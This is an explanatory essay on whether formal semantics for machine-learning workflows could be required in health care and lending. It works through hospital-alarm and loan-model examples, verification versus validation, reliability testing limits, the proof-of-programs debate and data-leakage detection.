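# Whether formal semantics for machine-learning workflows can be required in health care, finance and other high-stakes settings

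## Machine-learning workflows and what a formal semantics is

Machine learning is a way of making software whose behaviour comes largely from data. In supervised learning, an algorithm receives past cases with their known outcomes and searches for a rule that predicts the outcome from the case. The result is called a model, and a part of a larger system that gets its behaviour this way is called a learned component. A machine-learning workflow, or pipeline, is the sequence of steps from raw data through preparation, training and evaluation to the running model.

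A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of what each expression or step in a language means, which leaves no room for differing interpretations. Computer scientists have written such definitions for programming languages for more than half a century. Machine-learning workflows mostly lack them, and whether a regulator or a standard could require one where errors injure people or cost them money remains an open question. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure can harm its users, the public or the environment. Its examples include ventilators, radiation therapy machines and diagnostic assistance, but none come from finance. The broader term "high-stakes" also covers lending, where a wrong number can cause a household to lose its mortgage.

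### Two workflows, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants an alarm that warns nurses when a patient on an ordinary ward is likely to deteriorate. Its engineers collect the records of past stays: pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, blood tests, and whether the patient died or went to intensive care within 24 hours of each reading. They prepare the data by converting units, removing impossible values and filling gaps. Gaps are hard to fill well because a missing blood test may mean that no doctor was worried enough to order one. Training then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model, until its predictions fit the past outcomes well. To evaluate the model, the engineers run it on patients whose records were not used in training, and count the deteriorations it catches and the false alarms it raises. They then export the model to a file. A program on the hospital's server loads the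 file, reads new measurements every few minutes, and pages a nurse when the predicted risk passes a limit.

A bank that wants to predict loan default follows the same steps but faces different problems. It collects five years of its own loans and counts any loan that fell 90 days behind within two years as a default. Applicants the bank turned down have no outcome, so they are missing from the data, even though the model will have to score people like them. To prepare the data, an analyst replaces each missing income with the median and converts job categories to numbers. The analyst then trains and evaluates the model. An easy mistake at this stage is data leakage, which means building a model with information that will be missing when the model runs or that should have been kept for the final test. For example, if the table has a column for letters from the collections department, the model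 will do very well in evaluation but fail on new applicants, who have never had such a letter. After export, the bank's loan system runs the model on each application and refuses those whose predicted risk is too high.

The leaky loan model produces no error message. *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (Urban, 2024) associates such "insidious silent bugs" with data preparation and describes training as highly non-deterministic. Training often starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so two runs on the same loans can produce different models.

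### Meaning computed from parts

Scott and Strachey (1971), in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, introduced the idea of a formal semantics with binary numerals. A numeral is a string of symbols, and a number is the mathematical object for which the string stands. Every binary numeral is the digit 0, the digit 1, or a shorter numeral v with a 0 or a 1 added at the end. Four equations cover the four cases. The hollow brackets hold the symbols, and the whole expression stands for the number that those symbols denote:

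```
⟦0⟧  = 0
⟦1⟧  = 1
⟦v0⟧ = 2 × ⟦v⟧
⟦v1⟧ = 2 × ⟦v⟧ + 1
```

By the last equation, ⟦1101⟧ is 2 × ⟦110⟧ + 1. In turn, ⟦110⟧ is 2 × ⟦11⟧, and ⟦11⟧ is 2 × 1 + 1, or 3. So ⟦110⟧ is 6 and ⟦1101⟧ is 13. We can work this out without running a machine, and a machine that gives a different answer is wrong. This lets us settle whether a procedure is correct. For example, adding two numerals digit by digit, with carrying, is a procedure on strings, and we can prove from the equations that the resulting string always denotes the true sum. Scott and Strachey observe that before the definition, the question of whether the procedure was correct "did not even make sense".

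This style, which assigns a mathematical object to every phrase of a language, is now called denotational semantics. An operational semantics defines a program by the steps a machine takes to run it, and an axiomatic semantics defines it by the statements one can prove about it.

A trained model can have a semantics of the same kind. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a framework for writing neural networks inside a theorem prover, represents a model as a computation graph, which is a network of elementary operations, called operators, on arrays of numbers. Each operator has a mathematical meaning. The meaning of the whole graph G, written ⟦G⟧, is the function computed by evaluating each operator after those whose results it needs.

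Take a loan model far smaller than any real one. Its inputs are d, the applicant's debts divided by yearly income, and m, the number of missed payments:

```
score = max(0, 2 × d + m − 1)
```

The graph has four operators that, in order, double d, add m, subtract 1, and replace a negative result with 0. For d = 0.6 and m = 1, their outputs are 1.2, 2.2, 1.2 and 1.2, so ⟦G⟧(0.6, 1) = 1.2.

That answer assumes exact arithmetic. George and colleagues label the brackets with the kind of number used, because one graph can denote several functions. Over intervals, the input is a range. For m = 1 and any d from 0.5 to 0.7, the score lies between 1.0 and 1.4. In Float32, a common 32-bit number format, 0.6 has no exact representation and the score comes out near 1.20000005. This rounding error can change a decision if, for example, the bank refuses every score above 1.2 and its decision program stores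 the limit in a more precise format. Exact arithmetic throughout would let this applicant pass, but the Float32 score just exceeds the limit, so the bank refuses the applicant.

### Semantics, specification, verification, validation, certification

⟦G⟧ defines what the loan model computes, but whether 1.2 is the right score for this applicant depends on the specification, the statement of what a component must do. A text becomes a specification when people give it that authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner's view that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact", meaning that if the program doesn't match the specification, the program is at fault. A bank can have an exact semantics for its model but no specification if nobody has written down what scores the model should give. More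 realistically, it would have a partial specification, which fixes some properties and leaves the rest open. For example, it might require that, all else equal, more debt never lowers the score.

The bank may write that rule into its requirements and never check that the model follows it. Verification means showing that a component meets its specification. Urban defines this using sets: a property is the set of all functions that have it, and a model M has the property exactly when ⟦M⟧ belongs to that set. For the toy model the proof is short, because none of its steps (doubling, adding m, subtracting 1 and cutting off at 0) can make a larger d produce a smaller score. A network with thousands of weights needs a software tool called a verifier, which must itself be trustworthy. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, therefore ask for soundness,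 which means that whatever the verifier reports as proved must be true of the program's actual executions. They also concede that some tools are sound only for an idealised semantics, for instance one that uses real numbers where the program uses floating-point numbers.

Regulators use "verification" more loosely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses it to mean providing objective evidence that the outputs of a software development phase meet that phase's requirements. Testing and inspections of code and documents both count as verification.

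A model that provably obeys the debt rule can still predict badly, for example if every loan in the data dates from a boom and the bank now lends in a recession. No proof about ⟦G⟧ would reveal this problem. It has to be found through validation, which means showing that the specification and the component serve the real purpose, or in the FDA's wording that "software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses". Validation does not require a formal semantics. The FDA describes it as largely a matter of developing a "level of confidence", and a bank can gain considerable confidence by comparing a year of predictions with a year of repayments.

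Certification is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that a product meets stated requirements. A bank can validate its model thoroughly and still have no certificate, because no such body has examined it. A certificate is only as informative as the examination behind it. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology, warns buyers that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties the evaluators examined and the methods they used. For example, a certificate for how a loan system protects its passwords is not evidence of how well the system predicts defaults.

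### Degrees of exactness

People can describe any step of a workflow more or less precisely. The bank's treatment of missing incomes is simple enough to describe at five levels of precision.

Prose documentation might include the sentence "We replace missing incomes with the median." This leaves unclear whether the median is that of all applicants or only of those in the training data, and how it is calculated when an even number of incomes leaves two in the middle. A machine-readable record, such as a configuration file with the method, the columns and the version of the software library, shows what the analyst selected, but the remaining details depend on how the library works. An executable reference program determines these details for any table it is run on, but its output is correct by definition, even when it results from a bug.

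A formal semantics defines the step as a function of the training incomes. The function sorts the incomes in ascending order and returns the middle one if their number is odd, the mean of the middle two if it is even, and an explicit error if there are none. A machine-checked proof then establishes a claim about this function, such as that the bank's code computes it or that no test applicant's income can influence it. A program called a proof assistant checks the proof and accepts it only if every inference follows by the rules of logic.

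Real projects sometimes fall between rungs. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, reduces supervised learning to eight operations, including splitting the data, preparing it, fitting a model, evaluating it repeatedly during development and assessing it once at the end. Each operation accepts only certain types of input, and a separate check at run time rejects a second final assessment on the same test data. The specification is written in structured English and comes with two reference programs, one in Python and one in R. As Roth acknowledges, it has no inference rules or soundness proof. If the two programs ever disagreed, someone would have to read the English and decide which was right. This is much more than most workflows have, but it is not a formal semantics. ONNX, a widely used file format for moving trained models between tools, also falls in between. It gives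 its operators a mathematical meaning but, according to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), sometimes omits critical details.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, a language for putting questions about neural networks to verifiers, had no formal syntax or semantics, so developers of verifiers implemented mutually incompatible variants of it. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) also point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that without a semantics nobody can prove that a verifier answers the questions correctly. Their new version has a formal semantics, written in the proof assistant Agda as a library that also serves as the reference program.

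CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, is the usual example of a large piece of ordinary software with a machine-checked proof. Its developers used a proof assistant to show that the compiled program is equivalent to the source, provided that the source has no undefined behaviour. They had to do this proof only once. Urban and Miné describe the effort as massive, but add that avionics programmers who use the compiler need no extra effort.

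### Five levels of a workflow

A requirement for a formal semantics is incomplete unless it specifies what must have one. A machine-learning workflow has five candidates.

| Level | What a specification fixes | Hospital alarm | Loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What each record means, which records belong, how preparation changes them | Whether a reading's time is that of measurement or of entry | What counts as a default |
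| Training | The algorithm, the records it may use, the random choices, the stopping point, the final test | Which patients stay out of training | Which years of loans the algorithm may use |
| Trained model | The function ⟦G⟧, with all weights fixed | Risk as a function of vital signs | Risk as a function of the application |
| Execution | What the deployed program computes on its actual hardware | The number the hospital's server produces | The number the loan system produces |
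| Intended behaviour | What the component is for | Warning early enough for treatment to help | A true estimate of the chance of default |

Deployment of a trained model should aim for semantics preservation, meaning that the deployed program computes what the specified model computes, exactly or within a stated error. The Float32 applicant shows how this can fail. George and colleagues list other causes, including conversion between file formats and differing conventions for padding an image or masking part of an input. When preservation fails, a proof about the specified model may not hold for the program that the hospital or bank runs.

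Ordinary software also has levels, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as intention, specification, algorithm, program, machine code and physical execution. Each level sets the standard of correctness for the one below it. A programmer writes the algorithm to meet the specification, but in a learned component, training produces the rule that turns a pulse and a breathing rate into a risk. The hospital could therefore specify its training procedure down to the last random number, repeat it perfectly, and still not know what the alarm will do for a particular patient until it runs the model. An exact specification at one level does not guarantee one at the next, and the patient needs the alarm to behave as intended.

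### What "required" can mean

The strongest kind of requirement is a duty in a statute, or in a regulation made under one. Under a US regulation that took effect on 1 June 1997, manufacturers must validate the software in their medical devices. The regulation does not specify a method, and the FDA's guidance on validation recommends no specific technique.

An authority can also accept a standard as a means of compliance, or one way of meeting a legal requirement. Aviation authorities do this with DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. A developer may propose another way but must then persuade the authority that it is good enough. Sometimes a legislator or agency turns a standard into law. Since 2 February 2026, the US device regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, and manufacturers within its scope must comply.

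Supervisory guidance has no legal force. In the FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach if that approach satisfies the statutes and regulations. Firms still have a reason to follow guidance, because they then know what the agency expects and don't have to make their own case. A regulation could require every lender within its scope to give its models a formal semantics, while a supervisor's guidance could only recommend it.

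## The argument for a requirement and the objections to each premise

A regulator that wanted to make a formal semantics a legal duty would need a reason to impose the burden. The case rests on five premises:

1. Errors in health care, finance and similar settings do grave harm.
2. Many of these errors arise where developers leave the meaning of a step implicit.
3. Testing alone cannot exclude them.
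4. A formal semantics removes the ambiguity and makes proof possible.
5. Developers will not supply one unless someone requires it.

If all five premises are true, a requirement would prevent grave harm that developers would otherwise allow. A premise that is only partly true can still support a narrower requirement, such as one that covers the trained model but not the choice of data.

### Grave harm and unclear steps

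The National Academies point out that software that misreads medical data can lead to the wrong treatment and leave a patient worse off. Some errors are less serious than others. A missed deterioration on the ward can kill, while a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time. The National Academies define safety risk by both the frequency and the severity of harm, and call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. Setting this level too low can hold back useful inventions. For example, a ward could go without an alarm for three years while it waits for one that is fully specified. Safety engineers already vary their requirements by "safety integrity level", from 1, which might suit traffic lights, to 4, for the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft. A duty to supply a formal semantics could follow a similar scale.

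Lending fits this scheme poorly because the National Academies committee counts only physical harm to people, property or the environment as a safety matter, and excludes financial inequality and unfair decisions from its scope. A family that loses its house has still suffered grave harm by ordinary standards. But the case for preventing errors is stronger in hospitals, because a court can order a bank to compensate the family but cannot compensate a patient who has died.

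Some errors begin with an unclear step, for example when two tools pad an image differently, but many others don't. The National Academies describe an image classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. They also report that medical imaging systems trained on a university hospital's patients often do worse at hospitals that treat veterans or rural patients. These errors would still have occurred if every step of the systems had had an exact mathematical meaning. The second premise is only that "many" errors come from ambiguity, which is plausible, but a requirement based on it can be expected to remove only those errors.

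### What failure-free tests can establish

Suppose a component fails on each trial with some unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent. For the hospital's alarm, a trial is one patient's stay, and a failure means that the server produces no result or a different result from the specified one. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how large p could be after a clean run, we look for the value at which such a run would have only a 5 percent chance:

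```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n      (for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p)
```

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is, with 95 percent confidence, at most about 3/n, because any higher rate would produce no failures in n trials less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show that its alarm fails for no more than one patient in 10,000, the hospital needs 30,000 patients without a failure. A large group of hospitals may have records for that many patients and could run them all through the software. A single failure among the 30,000 would raise the bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, or one patient in 6,300. For flight software that may fail at most once in a billion flight hours, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years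 for a fleet of 1,000.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that no statistical method avoids this problem. Their example sets a still stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this target fails once in ten billion hours on average, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

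Butler and Finelli considered two ways to avoid the long testing time. One is to use a statistical model to extrapolate the fall in the failure rate during testing, since programmers normally fix each bug they find. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability dropped from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

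The other way is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Testers also can't establish independence for very reliable programs, because a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures even if they occurred once in ten million hours.

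None of this shows that proof succeeds where testing fails. Butler and Finelli say that no experiment can compare formal verification with redundancy at such low failure rates, and that the choice between them must rest on extrapolation or "nonexperimental reasoning". Anyone who recommends proof for software that must meet a one-in-a-billion failure rate is therefore relying on the logic of the method rather than measured results.

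Their argument also concerns software that reads many inputs every second. They calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. A loan system receives inputs less often than an autopilot and is easier to test in bulk. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that one can scientifically justify "relatively modest". Those levels may be enough for a hospital that tolerates one failure in 10,000 patients.

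The rule of three applies only if future cases resemble the tested ones, a condition that often fails for learned components. Testing a model on 30,000 city patients without a failure does not bound its failure rate among rural patients. Retraining also produces a different model, so the count of failure-free cases starts again from zero.

Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also know the right answer for each trial. If the specification doesn't define how the alarm fills a gap in the blood tests, two testers can disagree about whether an output is a failure. An exact semantics would therefore make tests more informative even if nobody proved anything. The bank would still have to wait two years to find out whether an applicant repays.

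A prediction can be wrong even when the software follows its specification exactly. The National Academies compare an image classifier that is right 97.0 percent of the time on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with the 99.9999999 percent that safety engineers commonly expect of a system. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone, and suggest surrounding the classifier with other sensors and safeguards. A formal semantics would not close the gap either, because the network computes exactly the function its weights define even when it mislabels the other 3 percent of images.

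### What a proof is about

Verification requires an exact description of what is being verified, which a formal semantics provides. The main objections to proving properties of software long predate neural network verification and apply to it with little change.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a proof convinces mathematicians only after colleagues have read it, restated it, generalised it and used it. Even then it can be wrong, as with Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture, which was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. They wrote that proofs about programs never go through this process because they are long and shallow and nobody will read them. They applied the same conclusion to software for air-traffic control and missiles, arguing that high stakes don't make verification possible.

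Proof assistants resolve much of this, since nobody has to read a machine-checked proof line by line. People need to trust the checker, which many projects share, and read the statement it has checked. De Millo and colleagues gave compilers as an example of programs whose specifications fill volumes that no one believes complete, but CompCert, a working C compiler, has since been proved correct. Once verification is possible, high stakes matter because they help determine whether it is worth doing.

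Other parts of their argument have held up better. People state requirements informally and programs are formal, so someone has to translate one into the other without a proof that the translation is right. For example, no theorem shows that the bank's debt rule captures prudent lending. De Millo and colleagues add that a proof has value only if the specification and the program have independent origins. If the bank found that its model broke the debt rule for high earners, it could exempt them and then prove that the model follows the rule, but the proof would be little evidence that the model is any good.

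They also objected that real specifications keep changing and that a proof about one version may not hold for the next. A lender that retrains its model every quarter would face this problem each time, although it could at least rerun an automatic verifier.

Finally, De Millo and colleagues feared that verification would make designers overconfident and lead them to remove safeguards. A programmer who sees the message "VERIFIED" knows that the program matches its specification, but not how safe it is or what it does outside its limits. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verification, had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified. A regulator that requires proofs should therefore still require fallbacks, such as a nurse who makes rounds even when the alarm is silent.

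The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor*. He credited the paper with excellent observations but objected that it offered a choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification and an unrealistic view of verification that only its most naive advocates held. He conceded that there were quite a few such advocates.

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which he called causal models of those structures. Deduction can verify an algorithm, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and a faulty memory chip can spoil its result no matter what anyone has proved. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform.

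The article provoked angry replies. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. He thinks more highly of a critique that his colleague Avra Cohn published a year after Fetzer's article, which attacked misleading claims about how much researchers had actually verified. Fetzer still has defenders, including Edgar Daylight, who writes on the history of computing. Daylight says that researchers make a category mistake when they promise that whatever they prove about a program will hold when it runs, because their proofs concern a mathematical model of the program.

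For a regulator, the two camps differ little. A proof shows that a property holds if the machine behaves as modeled, and engineers have to check that condition by other means, including tests. Paulson's reply is convincing against the claim that proof is useless, but the fourth premise is still weaker than it first sounds, because a semantics makes it possible to prove properties of a mathematical object. A separate argument has to connect that object to the hospital's server.

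In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe two weak points in this connection for neural networks. The first, which they call the embedding gap, lies between real cases and the numbers that represent them. For example, a program may encode "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. To save time, verifiers commonly consider every number in between, including values like 0.97 that correspond to no possible applicant. The second, the implementation gap, lies between the original network and the file that the verifier examines. In most publications in the field, researchers assume without saying so that a guarantee about one extends to the other. Cohn's complaint suggests an easy remedy for part of this problem, which is for any certificate based on a proof to state which object the proof is about.

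### Whether developers need compelling

Economists usually justify a mandate by pointing to a market failure, in which firms pursuing their own interests produce a worse result for society than was possible. The clearest candidate here is harm to outsiders. Patients suffer from the errors of an alarm that the hospital chose. A bank has good reason to avoid lending to people who will default, because it loses the money. But when it wrongly refuses a sound applicant, it loses only some interest, while the applicant may lose a house.

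Buyers also know less than sellers. A hospital can't easily tell a carefully specified alarm from a carelessly specified one, so a vendor that pays for precision may be unable to charge for it. A semantics for a common file format would serve every firm that uses the format, so each firm has a reason to let another pay for it. Cordeiro and colleagues add that existing tools have a large first-mover advantage, so a more rigorous replacement faces an "uphill battle".

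The National Academies offer some evidence that developers left to themselves do too little. They find that machine-learning researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, and that systems have reached the public without assurance of the properties that keep people safe. They argue that manufacturers should show that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, instead of leaving investigators to examine it after an accident. This supports a duty to show safety, but it supports a duty to supply a formal semantics only where developers can't show safety without one.

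Each of the market failures also has a milder remedy. Liability makes firms pay for harm to outsiders. Disclosure helps buyers, and the National Academies recommend disclosing models, data and test methods. A government could fund one good definition of a shared file format, which would be far cheaper than making every developer write its own. Some of this work is already being done voluntarily. Researchers have built two specification languages for neural networks, CAISAR and Vehicle, and a working group in the ONNX community is preparing a version of the format for safety-related systems. The fifth premise is most persuasive for steps that are private to one firm, such as the bank's preparation of its own loan data, because no outside group will define them and no customer will ask for a definition.

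A mandate can also do harm. Ashmore warns that standards tend to leave out measures that developers can't take in every case, so a developer that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. The National Academies note that standards are generally more flexible than regulations and quicker to update, though neither can be updated fast. A statute that named a particular formal language could remain in force after the tools that support the language are gone.

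### Positions today

Cordeiro and colleagues are the most committed to the fourth premise. They want tools with a rigorous semantics, support for closing both gaps, proofs that a separate program can check, and training that takes the specified properties into account. No existing tool does all of this. Ideally, they write, a single language would express the whole pipeline and its required properties, and would reject any program that violated them. As a more realistic short-term goal, they propose keeping today's separate tools and giving each a formally specified interface. They address their proposals to fellow researchers and include no legal duty.

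The National Academies doubt that developers can specify learned components in the traditional way, because it is unclear how one would specify, for example, that an image contains a car. They treat the training examples as the specification and consider it always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. In their view, developers should therefore specify how much data a component needs and how the data must vary, then rely on tests. The National Academies also judge verification methods to be orders of magnitude behind the best perception models, and see no feasible way to scale them to foundation models, the very large models that serve as a basis for many applications. Their assessment describes the field at the end of 2024.

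Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, consider a formal design specification of a learned model "generally not feasible", because the model learns its patterns from data. They suggest instead specifying the training data and its coverage, or breaking a component into smaller ones with simpler tasks. In *Safety*, a chapter of his textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), Christian Kästner advises engineers to treat every model as an unreliable component, since we may not even be able to say what a correct model would be.

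Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different levels of a workflow. The question about the car concerns intended behaviour, but a network that recognises cars still denotes an exact function on arrays of numbers. A regulator could require a definition of that function without requiring a definition of "car".

The main dispute is over how much a partial specification of behaviour can achieve. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that data can't be the whole specification. Their example is robustness, the requirement that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. This requirement covers inputs that are in no data set, so a network can't learn it from examples alone. The National Academies reply, in effect, that the changes that matter in practice, such as a change in the weather, often can't be described as simple alterations to an image.

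That reply has less force outside image recognition. Mohseni and colleagues themselves note that shallow and linear models of low-dimensional sensor data don't pose the same difficulties for formal verification. A ward alarm or a loan model that reads a few dozen numbers can be much closer to those models than to a car's vision system, if its developers keep the model simple.

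## Specifying data preparation and training

In their 2021 review of formal methods for machine learning, Urban and Miné found that the large majority verify trained networks, and they described training and data preparation as "critical but often neglected". Preparation looks easier to specify than training because the steps that fill gaps, convert units and join tables are ordinary programs. Data leakage, one of the worst mistakes an analyst can make in these steps, also has an exact definition.

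### Leakage from the test rows

The bank splits its table of past loans into training rows T and test rows S. Let Fit(T, S) stand for everything the workflow derives from the table before the final test, including the median that fills missing incomes, the choice of columns and the weights of the model. Nothing leaks from the test rows if

```
Fit(T, S) = Fit(T, S′)   for all T, S and S′
```

with the same random choices on both sides. In words, changing the test rows must not change anything fitted. The rule has the same form as non-interference in computer security, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs.

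One misplaced line of code can let test data affect the training data. Suppose the training rows contain incomes of 20, 30 and 40 (in thousands) and one missing value, and the test rows contain 90 and 100. If the analyst fills the missing value with the median before splitting the table, it becomes 40, the median of all five known incomes. If the test incomes were 10 and 15 instead, it would become 20, even though the original training data is the same. If the analyst splits the table first, the median comes only from the training incomes and is 30 in both cases.

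| Order of steps | Gap filled with, if test incomes are 90 and 100 | Gap filled with, if test incomes are 10 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Fill, then split | 40 | 20 |
| Split, then fill | 30 | 30 |

*Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* (Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, 2025) uses a symmetric definition of the absence of leakage, under which changing one input row may change the training data or the test data, but never both. Its example is a table of four rows, each holding a 3 or a 9. A program scales the values to the range from 0 to 1, then trains on the first two rows and tests on the last two. The rows 3, 9, 9, 9 become 0, 1, 1, 1. If the first row changes to 9, all rows are equal and the program outputs four zeros, so changing one row has changed both the training data and the test data.

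Taken literally, this definition also forbids the standard practice of computing the minimum and maximum from the training rows and applying them to the test rows, because changing a training row can then alter both the processed training rows and the processed test rows. The one-way rule allows this practice and is enough to keep the final test valid.

"Anything fitted" has to include choices people make. If an analyst trains ten models and keeps the one with the best test score, different test rows might have led to a different choice. The workflow then breaks the rule even if every program in it is correct.

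The rule doesn't cover every kind of leakage. The column for letters from the collections department reveals the outcome in the training rows themselves, so changing the test rows doesn't affect this leak. To exclude that column, the bank needs a second rule, for example that every value must be stored with the date the bank learned it and that the model may use only values known on the day of the application. A program can enforce this exactly if people record the dates truthfully. Neither rule would show that the bank had chosen the wrong outcome to predict.

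### How common leakage is, and how much it matters

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list includes a review of clinical epidemiology in which 48 of 71 papers had selected their input variables using the training and test data together, and a review of radiology that found some form of leakage in 39 of 50 papers.

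The total does not give an error rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected papers that report errors, and some of those papers name only the failures they found. The list covers published research rather than products in use, and it has no entry for finance.

Four of the papers, all on predicting civil wars, reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. One had filled gaps in the training and test data together, two had reused a filled-in data set incorrectly, and the fourth had used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better. Kapoor and Narayanan add that nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers. A regulator who receives only a prose description of a workflow couldn't catch such errors either.

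Roth reports results from a companion study that ran a clean and a leaky version of the same workflow on each of 2,047 data sets. The study compared them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case (such as a defaulter) above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Scaling the data before the split, the standard classroom example of leakage, changed the AUC by less than 0.005. Repeatedly checking evaluation scores and keeping the best result raised it by about 0.04, which could lift a mediocre model over a bank's threshold for approval.

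This seems to conflict with the civil war papers, where filling in missing values across the split helped overturn a finding. A likely explanation is that guessing each missing value from all the other columns can carry far more information about the test rows than a minimum and a maximum. Still, a rule that only told analysts to split the data before preparing it would miss much of the damage. Controlling who looks at the test scores, and how often, matters more.

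### A grammar that rejects leaky steps

Roth's grammar is an attempt to build that control into software. Its eight operations are *split*, *cv*, *prepare*, *fit*, *predict*, *evaluate*, *explain* and *assess*. An analyst uses *split* to divide a table into training, validation and test rows, and *cv* (cross-validation) to rotate which portion of the training rows is held back. The analyst may call *evaluate* on the validation rows as often as necessary while comparing models, but the test rows are reserved for *assess*.

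When *split* runs, it computes a fingerprint of the contents of each part and stores it in a registry with a label such as "train" or "test". Before doing any work, *fit* and the other guarded operations look up the fingerprint of the table they have received. If the table is missing from the registry or has the wrong label, the call stops with an error. Four constraints determine which calls fail:

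| Constraint | A call that fails | Rise in AUC that Roth associates with the error |
|---|---|---|
| One final assessment per test set | A second *assess* on the same test rows, even with another model | About 0.040 |
| Preparation after the split | *prepare* on the whole loan table | At most 0.005 |
| Matching types and labels | *fit* on test rows | 0.004 to 0.024 |
| No unregistered data in *fit* | *fit* on a table that never went through *split* | About 0.040 |

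These checks run when the analyst calls an operation. The analyst can still write the offending line, but it produces no score to report.

The protection covers only the eight operations. If the analyst fills in the missing incomes with ordinary Python code before calling *split*, the software treats the result as a normal table and registers it. Roth acknowledges this gap for columns derived by hand, but also says the grammar rejects workflows that use the whole table's outcomes to choose columns and then call *split*. The written specification doesn't seem to support that claim, because it places no condition on the table that *split* receives.

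An analyst can get round the checks in other ways that are just as simple. Restarting the session empties the registry. Splitting the same loans again with a different random seed creates a "new" test set, which the software will assess even though most of its rows were used to train or test earlier models. The checks miss columns of a type that the software can't fingerprint, and a setting turns the checks off. The grammar therefore suits an analyst who wants to avoid accidents. A supervisor who wanted evidence about a lender with a motive to cheat would need a registry that survives restarts and that the lender's analysts can't reset.

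The validation rows pose a subtler problem, since an analyst can compare hundreds of models on them and end up overestimating how well the best one performs. The software counts these evaluations but never blocks them. The rationale is that development requires them and that evaluating the chosen model on the untouched test rows will correct any overestimate.

Roth states the central guarantee as a refutable claim: a workflow that uses only the eight operations, in one session, with one split and no columns derived beforehand, will not produce a contaminated final assessment. Nobody has proved this. An outsider can check six of the eight conditions for a conforming implementation by calling the software and seeing which calls it rejects, which is convenient for a certification body. It is also unknown whether the grammar reduces mistakes in practice. Roth proposes an experiment with about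 25 students in each of two groups but has not yet run it.

### Checking notebooks for leakage

Urban and colleagues try to prove that existing code doesn't leak data. Data scientists often work in notebooks, documents made of short cells of code that they can run in any order. Urban and colleagues' method, abstract interpretation, replaces the actual data with a rough description of it and follows that description through the program. Here the description records which rows and columns of which file a table may depend on, and whether some step has mixed the rows.

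In the bank's notebook, reading the loan file would yield a table that depends on all the file's rows and has no mark. Selecting the first thousand loans narrows the range of rows the table depends on. Computing an average, scaling a column or filling gaps adds the mark. When one table reaches a training step and another reaches a testing step, the analysis raises an alarm if their rows overlap, or if they come from the same file and mixing has occurred.

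Urban and colleagues prove that this analysis is sound for a small language of table operations, so if it raises no alarm, the program has no leakage of this kind. However, it sometimes raises an alarm about a correct program. Rice's theorem implies that no automatic tool can be right about every program.

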